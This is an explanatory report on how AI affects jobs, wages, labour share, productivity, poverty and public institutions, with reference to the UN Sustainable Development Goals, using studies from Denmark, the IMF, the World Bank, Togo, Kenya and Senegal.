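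The study compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT appeared. If users' earnings had grown by 5% and non-users' by 3%, the estimated effect would have been 2%. The actual estimates were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. This was also true for people who used chatbots daily or reported large time savings.

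The work of chatbot users did change. Of the users who saved time, 85% spent it on other tasks. About 17% of users took on entirely new tasks where the employer promoted chatbots, compared with 8% where it did not. The new tasks included checking AI output and drafting rules for its use. Users were also somewhat more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. People who change occupation may be more ambitious to begin with, so chatbots did not necessarily cause the faster growth.

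Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment in Denmark, as in the United States, had fallen among young people in occupations exposed to AI. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young people's jobs any more than other workplaces had.

This result is a serious problem for the view that AI caused the fall, though it does not refute it. Suppose firms with AI cut junior hiring by 10%, and their competitors do the same because they are losing customers or expect to adopt AI soon. Comparing the two groups of firms gives an effect of zero, while comparing exposed with unexposed occupations gives 10%. Now suppose AI has no effect, but remote work makes all office employers less willing to train beginners. Comparing firms again gives zero, this time correctly, but comparing occupations wrongly suggests that AI reduced hiring. Firms that adopt AI may also have been growing faster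 already, which could hide some losses.

The Danish records also stop 18 months before the American ones, and AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves mostly arrived during that gap. An average for all users can also hide a loss among beginners, although Humlum and Vestergaard checked young workers separately at the workplace level and found no such loss.

Other work from 2026, summarised by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is mixed. Tucker finds a similar pattern by age and industry in American government records, with fewer young people entering work exposed to AI. Hyman and colleagues see signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, which reduced hiring alone would not explain. Lambert and Schindler find, from online career profiles and job adverts, that remote work accounts for much of the link between exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied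 a similar method to the ADP records and found that exposure still predicted fewer junior hires.

According to Humlum and Vestergaard, Yotzov and colleagues asked firms about generative AI and found that many used it but few noticed much effect on employment. This is weaker evidence than payroll records, because a manager who leaves a junior post empty may not think of it as an effect of AI.

### The US labour share

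In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income, International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). If this continues, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers received less than half.

The labour share falls when output per hour grows faster than real pay per hour. If output per hour rises by 2% and pay by 1%, a share of 50% falls to about 49.5%. AI could cause this by taking over tasks, because the income from those tasks then goes to the owners of software and computers instead of workers.

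The ADP figures give a rough upper limit on how much the shortfall in young workers' jobs could have lowered the labour share. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. If AI caused the whole 19% gap, and none of the missing workers found another job, total employment would be about 1% lower. If those workers would have earned 60% of average pay, and output stayed the same, the labour share would be about 0.3 percentage points lower. That is almost enough to explain why the share is just below half instead of just above it, but the assumptions are extreme, and the share was already several points below its 1970s level before ChatGPT existed.

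Productivity figures don't suggest that AI is replacing workers on a large scale either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown by 2.1% over the year, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. If firms were producing the same output with far fewer people, that growth rate should have jumped.

AI may also have lowered the labour share without replacing workers. Chip makers and cloud companies earn large profits from the boom in data-centre construction with relatively few employees. Gross domestic income also includes depreciation, the value that equipment loses each year. Servers lose value quickly, so buying more of them can lower workers' share of gross income even if their share of income after depreciation is stable. It is too early to attribute the fall in 2026 to AI. If AI did play a part, investment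 in data centres may have contributed more than job losses did.

For Goal 10, a lower labour share usually means more inequality, because rich households own most stocks and businesses. But the labour share is a rough indicator of inequality, since it includes a chief executive's salary and excludes dividends paid into a nurse's pension fund.

### Workload, monitoring and data labelling

The ILO expects AI to change the quality of more jobs than it eliminates. AI can remove dull work, but it can also make a job more tiring. If a chatbot answers the simple questions, for example, staff spend more of their day with angry customers. The Danish results show that most workers filled the time they saved with other tasks and that their earnings did not rise, so some may be doing more for the same pay.

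Software also increasingly does the work of a supervisor, which researchers call algorithmic management. It can assign shifts, track how fast people work, rate them and recommend whom to dismiss. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms. About 90% of firms in the United States used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition includes simple software without AI, so these figures do not mean that algorithms run most workplaces. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but many worried about unclear responsibility and workers' health.

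Such a system can reduce a delivery rider's freedom without giving an order. The rider may refuse any job, but loses income if the app then offers fewer. The company also knows what each rider has accepted in the past, and could use this to offer each one as little as possible. The World Bank argues that AI strengthens the market power of ride-hailing and delivery platforms. The same software could also share out shifts more fairly than a manager who has favourites, or warn that a driver has been on the road too long. A European Union directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2, 2026, requires a human to decide whether to close a platform worker's account.

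AI also creates jobs, some of them very poor. Data labellers mark objects in images, rate chatbot answers and flag abuse so that models can learn from the results. (Strictly, this is a direct effect, because their work is part of making an AI system.) A *Time* investigation in 2023 found that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through the contractor Sama took home $1.32 to $2 an hour.

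Such a job can advance one goal and fall short of another. At $2 an hour for a 40-hour week, a labeller who supports a family of five earns about $2.30 per person per day. The UN's poverty measure adjusts for prices, which are much lower in Kenya than in the United States, so this income counts for considerably more and probably puts the family above the extreme poverty line of $3.00. In that case, the job helps with target 1.1. But if the labeller reads descriptions of abuse all day, without counselling or a secure contract, the job does not meet the aims of target 8.8.

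### Informal work and missing insurance

The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that 4.5% of jobs in developing countries are at risk from automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The shares of jobs that AI could make more productive are much closer, at 16.2% and 18.7%. It also finds that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI, although these sectors may have been growing anyway.

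Limited internet access makes the outlook less favourable for poorer countries. Office workers whose jobs AI might automate usually have a connection, even in low-income countries, so AI can affect their jobs quickly, but many of the workers it could assist have no internet access. In Guinea-Bissau, only 4.3% of shop assistants have access, compared with nearly all of them in Poland. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to AI, but only a tenth of the people in them are online, so only 1.2% of workers can use AI in an exposed job. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poorer countries may experience the disruption before the benefits.

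They also think standard indices overstate both the benefits and the harms of AI in these countries, because people with the same job title do less analytical work there. A secretary, for example, may spend more of the day on paper files and visitors. The evidence is indirect, since they inferred the tasks of workers in many poorer countries from those workers' answers about using computers.

Low wages give workers less protection from AI than from robots. A $50,000 machine is not worth buying to replace a clerk on $200 a month, but a $20 monthly AI subscription costs a tenth of the clerk's pay. Some office workers in poorer countries, such as call centre staff, also serve foreign companies, which may automate the work without considering local wages.

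The clerk's prospects after losing the job depend on unemployment insurance. Worldwide, only about one unemployed person in six receives unemployment benefits, according to the ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26*, and in low-income countries hardly anyone does. Benefits can give a clerk in Denmark months to look for a similar job, but a clerk without benefits or savings has to find some income within days, usually in informal work without a contract, pension or sick pay. About nine in ten workers in low-income countries already work informally.

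The loss then spreads to people who have never used AI. Suppose 100 clerks lose their jobs in a town where 1,000 street vendors together take home $100,000 a month. If the clerks start selling too, and customers spend no more than before, the average vendor's monthly income falls from $100 to $91. Unemployment, an indicator for target 8.5, does not change because everybody is working. But the poorest 40% are worse off, which counts against target 10.1.

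Fewer office jobs would also affect women who have not started work yet. In today's rich countries, clerical jobs gave many women their first well-paid work outside the home. Gmyrek and colleagues fear that AI will stop clerical work from doing the same for women in poorer countries. Few jobs are at risk there, but they make up a large share of the good jobs available.

Self-employed people with a phone and a connection could gain from AI without relying on an employer to share the benefit. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* by giving small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. On average it made no difference. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results, while those who had been struggling did worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems.

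## Growth, poverty and the gap between countries

AI can affect people who never use it by making the whole economy more productive, which may raise their wages or lower the prices they pay. The goals rely heavily on such growth. Target 8.1 calls for growth of at least 7% a year in the least developed countries, and few countries have cut extreme poverty (target 1.1) for long without growing. Goal 10 also aims to reduce inequality between countries. But none of its indicators measures the gap in average income between rich and poor countries, so AI could widen that gap for years without worsening any of them.

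### A low estimate of the productivity gain

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates AI's effect on the US economy with a short multiplication based on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when an activity becomes cheaper, economy-wide productivity rises by about the activity's share of the economy times the percentage fall in its cost. If haulage makes up 5% of the economy and its costs fall by 10%, productivity rises by about 0.5%.

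For AI, the activities are the tasks that make up people's jobs. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up account for about 20% of wages.
2. Using AI is profitable for 23% of these tasks, so AI affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of an affected task by 27%, the average in early experiments.
4. Labour makes up a little over half of a task's total cost, so the total falls by 14.4%.

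Total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, therefore rises by 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu also gives a lower figure, about 0.55%, that allows for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports this lower figure alongside a 1% to 1.5% rise in gross domestic product (GDP). GDP rises more than productivity because firms that become more productive also invest more.

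Two of the inputs look dated. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for one task. A single subscription to a language model now covers many tasks. The 27% comes from people using early chatbots for short pieces of work, but AI can now carry out complex tasks by itself, as the World Bank notes in its 2026 report.

The table repeats the calculation with larger inputs. The second and third rows are illustrations, since nobody has measured these inputs for the AI of 2026. The last row uses figures from the economists Aghion and Bunel, which *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) compares with Acemoglu's.

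| Inputs | Exposed tasks | Profitable share of those | Saving in labour cost | Labour's share of cost | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% |
| The same, but half of exposed tasks are profitable | 20% | 50% | 27% | 53.5% | 1.4% |
| Larger inputs for 2026 | 40% | 50% | 40% | 53.5% | 4.3% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |

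Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate disagreements about each one produce a tenfold disagreement about the result. Aghion and Bunel's range is 0.7% to 12.4%, and Acemoglu's estimate is just below the low end.

Hulten's theorem works best for small changes. When AI makes some tasks very cheap, the economy depends more on the tasks AI cannot do. Even if AI did a tenth of the economy's work at no cost, the same resources would produce only about 11% more (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). Much larger gains require AI to take on more kinds of work, because the cost of that tenth could not fall any further.

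### Reasons for higher forecasts

Some economists expect larger gains because AI might speed up research as well as routine work. Speeding up a routine task raises output once, but faster research could make output grow faster every year. If AI lifted annual productivity growth from 1% to 1.5%, output would be about 5% higher after ten years and 16% higher after thirty. Aghion and Bunel include this possibility in their case for optimism. These gains depend on laboratories, trials and factories keeping pace with the new ideas.

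AI could also make new goods and services possible. Acemoglu agrees that this would matter more than doing existing work faster. He told Lichtenberg that podcasts, for example, greatly expanded the demand for news. The multiplication above leaves out these products because a task that nobody does yet has no share of the economy.

In June 2026, Acemoglu also argued that huge gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, and that the models of the time were too weak at work that needs judgement. Models have since become better at long and difficult tasks, so the view that only about 5% of the economy's tasks are worth automating is harder to defend. But better models do not remove slower obstacles, such as the need for hospitals to reorganise their wards and for ministries to change their procedures.

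The goals expire in 2030, so it matters how soon any gains from AI arrive. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's method with an adoption timeline based on the commercial web and cloud computing, which firms took up over many years. If a gain of 4.3% arrived evenly over ten years, about 1.7% would arrive in the first four. With a slow start, less would arrive before the deadline.

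### Why countries may gain unequally

A country's industries determine how much of its work AI can affect. By the measure Cerutti and colleagues use, about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries, where many people farm or do other manual work. (This measure is broader than the ILO's index of exposure.) Lower exposure means less disruption, but also fewer tasks where AI can produce savings.

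People also need electricity, a connection and money for data. Inter Press Service's *Prioritize Social Inclusion as Rapid Transformations Risk Leaving Millions Behind* (2026) gives a UN estimate that 2.2 billion people, 26% of the world's population, had no internet access in 2025. In many poorer countries, five gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15% of the average person's total budget, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A business with internet access may still lack staff who can tell when the AI's advice is wrong.

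The ownership of AI affects who keeps the savings. A few companies in a handful of countries control the most advanced models, the chips and the data centres. If AI saves a bank in Ghana $10 million a year and the bank pays a foreign supplier $4 million for it, Ghana keeps $6 million. A supplier with no rivals could charge almost the full $10 million. Competition limits what suppliers can charge, and Cerutti and colleagues point to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have released models that others can run themselves.

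AI can also weaken the advantage of low wages. Suppose an office task takes an hour and costs $30 in the United States or $3 in the Philippines. Sending it abroad saves $27. If AI halves the time in both countries, the saving falls to $13.50, which may no longer cover the cost of managing a distant team. The Filipino worker may then lose the contract despite being twice as productive. Cerutti and colleagues cite earlier research on robots that found a similar danger, in which richer countries gain and output in developing countries may fall.

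### The IMF's estimate of the gap

Cerutti and colleagues work at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. They estimate the gain in each group of countries by scaling a benchmark:

**Gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure) / (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure) × access**

Exposure is the share of workers in occupations that rank above the median for overlap with AI's abilities. Preparedness is an index from 0 to 1 that averages scores for digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and openness, and regulation. Access equals 1 if a country can obtain AI technology freely.

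For the benchmark, the IMF team used earlier simulations for the United Kingdom, which gave productivity gains of 1.3% to 3.4% over ten years. Scaled to the United States, the range is 1.5% to 4.3%. The upper figure is comparable with the third row of the table above and with information technology's contribution to American productivity growth between 1995 and 2006, which was about 0.47 percentage points a year.

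Scaling productivity gains by exposure and preparedness makes them much smaller in low-income countries than in the United States. In construction and in services sold at home, low-income countries have an exposure of 0.47 and a preparedness of 0.35, while the United States has 0.67 and 0.77. Their productivity gain is therefore (0.47 × 0.35)/(0.67 × 0.77), or about 32% of the American gain. In farming, mining, manufacturing and transport, it is about 18%.

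The team then put these gains into a model of the world economy in which households save, firms invest and regions trade. The table shows how much higher GDP is after ten years than it would have been without AI.

| Region | Low scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Advanced economies outside the US, EU and Switzerland | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
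| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging markets in Asia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| World | 1.3% | Nearly 4% |

The gap in output between the United States and low-income countries is two to one, smaller than the gap in productivity. One likely reason is that poorer countries also benefit from cheaper imports. The world totals are close to the OECD's range of 1.3% to 3.8%, but this only weakly confirms them, because both organisations rely partly on the same kind of evidence about how much labour AI saves.

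Even in the high scenario, relative incomes change only slightly. If American incomes rise by 5.4% and those in low-income countries by 2.7%, the ratio between them grows by 2.6% in a decade. A poor country could offset that by growing 0.3 percentage points a year faster for some other reason. The difference looks larger in dollars, because an average income of $80,000 would rise by $4,320 and one of $1,000 by $27.

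Limits on access to AI would widen the gap. In one scenario, export restrictions halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging markets other than China. This lowers their output gain by about 1 percentage point on average and leaves the American gain more than three times that of low-income countries. In another scenario, poorer countries become as well prepared for AI as the best performers in their own group. This helps, but a gap remains because preparation does not turn a farming economy into one with large banking and software sectors.

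The model also includes a risk for exporters in poorer countries. In the model, AI raises productivity in American services such as education and healthcare, which makes them cheaper relative to the same services abroad. The dollar then loses value against poorer countries' currencies after adjusting for prices, so American goods become cheaper for buyers in those countries and their own exports become harder to sell in the United States.

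The main weakness of the IMF's estimate is that the unequal gains follow almost directly from the scaling formula. The formula assumes that a country with half the preparedness gets half the productivity gain, and nobody has yet observed enough countries using AI to check this. The model also leaves out unemployment and inequality within countries. It may understate China's gain, because it measures exposure by people's jobs and so excludes gains from better factory robots. These problems affect the size of the estimated gap between countries more than its direction. It would be surprising if countries with poor internet connections and few trained staff gained most from AI in office work, though this may not apply to AI advice given by telephone.

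In *The Next Great Divergence*, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) bases its argument on an earlier divergence between countries. In 1800, most countries were poor, life expectancy was below 40, few people could read, and average incomes hardly differed between regions. By 1900, the industrial countries were far ahead. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could also widen the gaps in people's capabilities and in how well governments work, unless policy changes.

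UNDP estimates that AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. Those users are about one in eight people in developing countries (about 840 million of roughly 6.8 billion), compared with about one in four elsewhere (360 million of some 1.4 billion). The gap is wider between individual countries, with two in three people using AI in some rich economies and about 5% in many poor ones.

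These figures count a pupil who asks one question a month the same as a company that automates its accounts, so they do not measure the gap in productivity. The historical comparison is also limited, because steam power required coal, iron and engineers, whereas a farmer can get advice from an AI model over the phone. Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, cautions about all such forecasts in *The Next Great Divergence*, recalling Thomas Edison's prediction that films would make books obsolete.

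### The case for catching up

The World Bank is more hopeful, partly because AI has spread so quickly. It says the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. That is fast, but these countries have about three-quarters of the world's people, and they do not include the poorest countries.

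Poor countries can adapt existing AI tools to local languages and needs without paying for the most expensive step, training the best models. The World Bank is especially interested in what it calls "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls or basic phones, even where power and internet access are limited.

The strongest reason to expect a large benefit is the shortage of experts. In remarks published as the United Nations' *World Bank / World Development Report*, Gaurav Nayyar, the director of the World Bank report, said there were too few doctors to diagnose disease and too few experts to support farmers. Training them can take generations. Suppose a nurse working alone diagnoses 50% of cases correctly and AI raises this to 70%, while a specialist in a city hospital improves from 85% to 88%. The same software helps the nurse's patients almost seven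 times as much. (These percentages are invented.)

Acemoglu's calculation would miss much of this benefit. It weights each task by what the economy already spends on it, so a diagnosis that no doctor currently makes gets no weight. The IMF's method has a similar limitation, because it measures exposure by the jobs people now hold. Both may understate what AI can do for health and farming in poor countries. Much of the gain might not appear in GDP, since a child who survives malaria counts towards Goal 3 many years before earning an income.

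Advice is useful only to people who can act on it. A nurse needs medicine as well as a diagnosis, and a farmer may need credit to buy the recommended seed. Trials of monsoon forecasts in India and of an AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya produced very different results, and the Kenyan adviser gave no benefit on average. There is good reason to think AI can help where experts are scarce, but little evidence that it will do so widely enough to raise a country's income.

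The World Bank does not expect growth to change quickly either. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports the Bank's forecast that developing economies will grow by 3.6% in 2026, with the slowest rise in income per person since the pandemic. The Bank thinks AI, clean energy and regional trade could make the 2030s their most prosperous decade since the 1970s, if they prepare in time. Most of that improvement would come after the goals expire in 2030.

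### Call centres as a test

Call centres are an early test of these competing expectations. Their work is largely conversations that AI can handle, and many of their customers are companies in richer countries that chose them for their lower wages. If AI removes the advantage of cheap labour, jobs should disappear there first. If it mainly makes workers more productive, the centres could improve their service and win more business.

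The number of call centre jobs worldwide has started to fall. Revelio Labs, a company that analyses workforce data, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. That timing makes AI a plausible cause but does not prove it, because companies also changed their spending and their customers moved to apps and websites.

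In the Philippines, one of the largest exporters of these services, the industry association says the industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, The Straits Times, November 2026). The association has an interest in reporting growth, and its total includes firms that do accounting and other office work for foreign clients, so the number of people answering calls may have grown less or even fallen.

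Call centre jobs can grow in the Philippines even as they decline globally. Suppose an American company has 600 call centre workers at home and 400 in Manila, and AI takes over 30% of the calls. The company now needs 700 workers. To save the most money, it would keep all 400 in Manila and only 300 at home. But if AI takes over the simple calls that used to go to Manila, the company would keep all 600 at home and only 100 in Manila. The company cuts 300 jobs in both cases, but Manila loses none of its jobs in the first and three-quarters of them in the second.

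So far, the figures look more like the first case. But companies may move a larger share of the remaining work to cheaper countries before automating it, which would make the current growth temporary. The 2025 figure also does not measure how many more people the industry would have hired without AI.

In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left their jobs found other work in customer service, sales or office roles, but usually for less pay. A fall in pay counts against target 8.5 on decent work even when the worker is never unemployed.

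The loss could be greatest in countries that have not yet built a service export industry. Service exports gave the Philippines and India a way to earn foreign currency without first building many factories. If an African city plans to train 50,000 people for call centres and no foreign company comes, the loss will not appear in payroll records, because the jobs never existed. Exporters might still find other work, such as adapting AI to local languages or checking its output for foreign clients, but that work would have to employ a great many people to replace a call centre industry.

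### How growth reduces poverty

Growth lowers the official poverty rate only if it reaches people below the line. A simple model shows how much this matters. Assume that incomes are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, a reasonable approximation for most countries outside the very top incomes. The poverty rate then depends on the average income (m), the poverty line (L) and the Gini coefficient (G), which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has everything:

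**σ = √2 × Φ⁻¹((1 + G)/2)**

**Poverty rate = Φ(ln(L/m)/σ + σ/2)**

Here σ (sigma) measures how spread out incomes are, and ln is the natural logarithm. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation.

In a hypothetical country with an average income of $6 a day, a poverty line of $3 and a Gini of 0.40, sigma is 0.742, the expression in the second bracket is −0.564, and 28.6% of people are poor. The table shows what happens when the economy grows.

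| Case | Average income per day | Gini | Poverty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | $6.00 | 0.40 | 28.6% |
| 10% growth, shared evenly | $6.60 | 0.40 | 24.4% |
| 10% growth, more inequality | $6.60 | 0.43 | 28.1% |
| 2.7% growth, shared evenly | $6.16 | 0.40 | 27.4% |

If inequality doesn't change, 10% growth lifts 4.2% of the population out of poverty. If the Gini also rises from 0.40 to 0.43, almost all of that benefit disappears, although the country is just as rich on average. That is a large rise for a single decade, and AI might raise inequality by much less, or lower it if cheap advice mostly helped poor farmers.

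But AI's contribution to growth may also be much less than 10%. The last row uses the IMF's high scenario for low-income countries. In that scenario, the poverty rate falls by 1.2 percentage points over ten years, and a rise in the Gini from 0.40 to 0.41 would cancel the improvement. In the low scenario, with growth of 0.9%, the poverty rate falls only to 28.2%.

Growth matters more, relative to inequality, in a poorer country. If average income is $3.50 a day and the Gini is 0.40, 56.5% of people are below the poverty line. Growth of 10% cuts this to 51.4%, or to 53.6% if the Gini also rises to 0.43. The rise in inequality cancels less than half of the reduction in poverty, because so many people are just below the line that even unequal growth lifts many of them over it.

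The model treats all growth as household income, which overstates how much households gain. If a mine or a foreign-owned data centre produces the extra output, much of the money may go to its owners or to the government, which can pass some of it on through taxes and benefits. Poor households gain more directly when AI makes their own farms more productive or their food cheaper.

Lakner, Mahler and colleagues (2022), in *How much does reducing inequality matter for global poverty?*, made a more realistic calculation with data from 166 countries and allowed for household incomes in surveys not rising one for one with GDP. They projected that 7.4% of the world's people would be extremely poor in 2030 if inequality did not change. If the Gini in every country fell by 1% a year, for example from 0.40 to 0.396 in the first year, the rate would be 6.3%, or 89 million fewer people. This was a larger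 projected reduction than from adding one percentage point to every country's annual growth.

Lakner and colleagues' projection uses an older poverty line of $1.90, so it is not comparable with the UN's current forecast of about 9%, but its comparison between growth and inequality is still useful for judging AI. The IMF's high scenario adds only about 0.27 percentage points a year to growth in low-income countries, roughly a quarter of the extra growth that Lakner and colleagues tested. Their simulation does not show how a government could lower inequality every year for a decade, which few have managed.

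*The New Economics of Social Inclusion* (2026), the UN's World Social Report 2026 from its department for economic and social affairs (UN DESA), examines whether economic progress and social inclusion go together. Its new dashboard uses 25 years of data from 168 countries to compare their economic, digital and energy transformations with how far people share in the results. According to Inter Press Service, Malta, Ireland, the United States, Singapore and China lead on transformation, but none is among the five most inclusive countries.

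This ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the two scores were unrelated, the top fives would have an 86% chance of not overlapping, and even fairly closely related scores could produce different lists. The ranking does show that a country can lead in technology without leading in inclusion, but not whether technology caused the exclusion.

According to the report, income inequality rose in more than 50 countries between 2000 and 2024, including 23 high-income ones, so the rise was common but far from universal. Xinhua's *UN report urges social inclusion amid rapid global transformation* (2026) warns that unequal access to AI skills could widen the gaps further. Global Issues reports that the UN also wants governments to judge growth by poverty, health, education and job security as well as GDP.

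UN DESA estimates that countries that delay investing in social protection by ten years could end up with 12% less output than those that invest early. That is more than four times the gain from AI in low-income countries under the IMF's high scenario. The two figures come from different models, and countries that invest early may be better governed in other ways, so the true difference could be much smaller. The poorest countries would have trouble paying for either social protection or AI, since nearly half of them are in debt distress or at high risk of it.

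## Public institutions, tax and trust

Growth reduces poverty more when a government can tax some of the extra income and spend it well, and a new medicine helps few people without a health service to deliver it. Goal 16 (peace, justice and strong institutions) and Goal 17 (finance and partnerships) cover these government functions. Target 16.6 calls for effective and accountable institutions, 16.10 for access to information and basic freedoms, and 17.1 for better tax collection. If AI changes how well governments do these things, it also affects people who depend on public clinics, schools and benefits.

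### Finding poor households in Togo

Many governments do not know what their people earn, because most workers have no payslip. Programmes for the poor therefore have to guess who is poor, and they can leave out poor households (exclusion errors) or accept households that are not poor (inclusion errors).

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo sent emergency cash to people's phones through a programme called Novissi. Researchers used surveys to train a model to recognise patterns of phone use associated with poverty, and its predictions helped decide who got the money. According to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, this method missed 4% to 21% fewer poor households than paying everyone in selected areas. If paying by area had missed 500 of every 1,000 poor households, the phone method would have reached 20 to 105 more.

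The method did not unfairly disadvantage women or any ethnic, religious or age group, but it could not reach the roughly 15% of households without a mobile phone. J-PAL adds that older methods may do better when a government has more time and data. Togo's success is therefore mainly evidence that AI can help in an emergency.

*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which cash improved recipients' food security and mental health and made them feel better off. AI contributed only the part of this benefit that came from choosing recipients more accurately.

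The researchers also tried to measure the programme's benefits from phone data, and the results did not match the surveys. Related data and methods could predict who was poor, but they missed the improvement in people's lives. A ministry that relied on them to judge the programme might have cancelled it even though it worked.

### Kenya's health insurance premiums

Kenya has used a similar idea on a much larger scale, with worse results. In October 2024, its new Social Health Authority (SHA) began charging households 2.75% of their income for public health insurance, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month. About 83% of Kenyan workers have informal jobs, according to The Elephant's *Hiding behind AI* (2026), so SHA estimates their income from 43 characteristics, such as the material of their roof and whether they own a radio. This method, which economists call a proxy means test, uses a linear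 regression, a simple form of machine learning that gives each answer a weight and adds up the results.

Journalists rebuilt the model used by Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) from SHA's list of variables and the 2021 household survey on which SHA had trained it. According to Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya*, the rebuilt model overestimated the spending of 80% of the poorest households and underestimated that of more than 60% of the richest. Of the households in the poorest 40%, it wrongly placed 39% above that group.

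These errors follow from the mathematics. A regression that explains only some of the differences between households pulls its predictions towards the average. Because this one predicts the logarithm of spending, the usual pattern is roughly:

**predicted spending / typical spending = (actual spending / typical spending)^R²**

The model explained 46% of the variation in rural areas (R² = 0.46). For a rural family that spends half the typical amount, it predicts on average 73% of typical spending (0.5^0.46), so the family's premium is about 45% too high. For a rural family that spends twice the typical amount, it predicts 138%, so the family pays about 31% too little. These figures ignore the minimum payment. The errors are smaller in towns, where R² was 0.66.

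SHA says the system is fair. By its figures, 92% of informal households have a premium of 850 shillings a month or less (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). But a premium that is low by national standards can still be too high for a particular household. A premium of 650 shillings is meant for someone with a monthly income of about 23,600. A family with an income of 6,500 should pay the 300-shilling minimum, and if it is charged 650, it loses a tenth of its income.

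SHA has a better argument when it compares the new system with the old one. Under the old system, informal workers paid up to 5% of their income and some high earners only 0.17%, according to Radio Generation's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. Informal workers paid a flat 500 shillings, and 45% of the households assessed now pay between 300 and 500. However, informal workers could choose whether to join the old system, and membership is now compulsory.

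The rebuilt model may differ from the real one, because SHA did not release its weights and may have made later adjustments. But SHA's consultants, IDinsight, warned before the launch that the system was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". IDinsight also proposed changes, but these made the rebuilt model less accurate when the journalists tested them.

David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told reporters that the government had to choose between overcharging poor people and undercharging rich ones. It chose to avoid undercharging the rich, who would never report the mistake, and expected poor people to appeal. A more accurate model would have made this political decision less harmful, but the government would still have had to make it. The decision also relied on a working appeals process, and one woman in Nairobi who appealed was refused without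 being given a reason, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

More than 20 million people have registered with SHA, but only about 5 million pay regularly. Some people may be unable to afford the premiums, and others may see little value in the insurance because hospitals complain that SHA has not paid them. People who stop paying risk facing large bills or losing access to treatment, which harms progress on target 3.8 (health coverage for everyone).

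Selection by people can also go wrong. In *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem*, Maritim, Mbau and colleagues found exclusion errors and mistrust in a Kenyan health programme for the very poor that relied partly on under-resourced community health workers.

### Choosing whom to audit

Tax authorities use AI to choose which returns to examine more closely. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes such systems in the United States and reports that the Treasury recovered more than $375 million in 2023 with an improved AI process against cheque fraud. It is impossible to say how much AI added without knowing what the older process would have recovered.

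In an experiment in Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of the year's audits and a simple risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) report in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* that the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47% less evasion than the inspectors' audits. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. An earlier version, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

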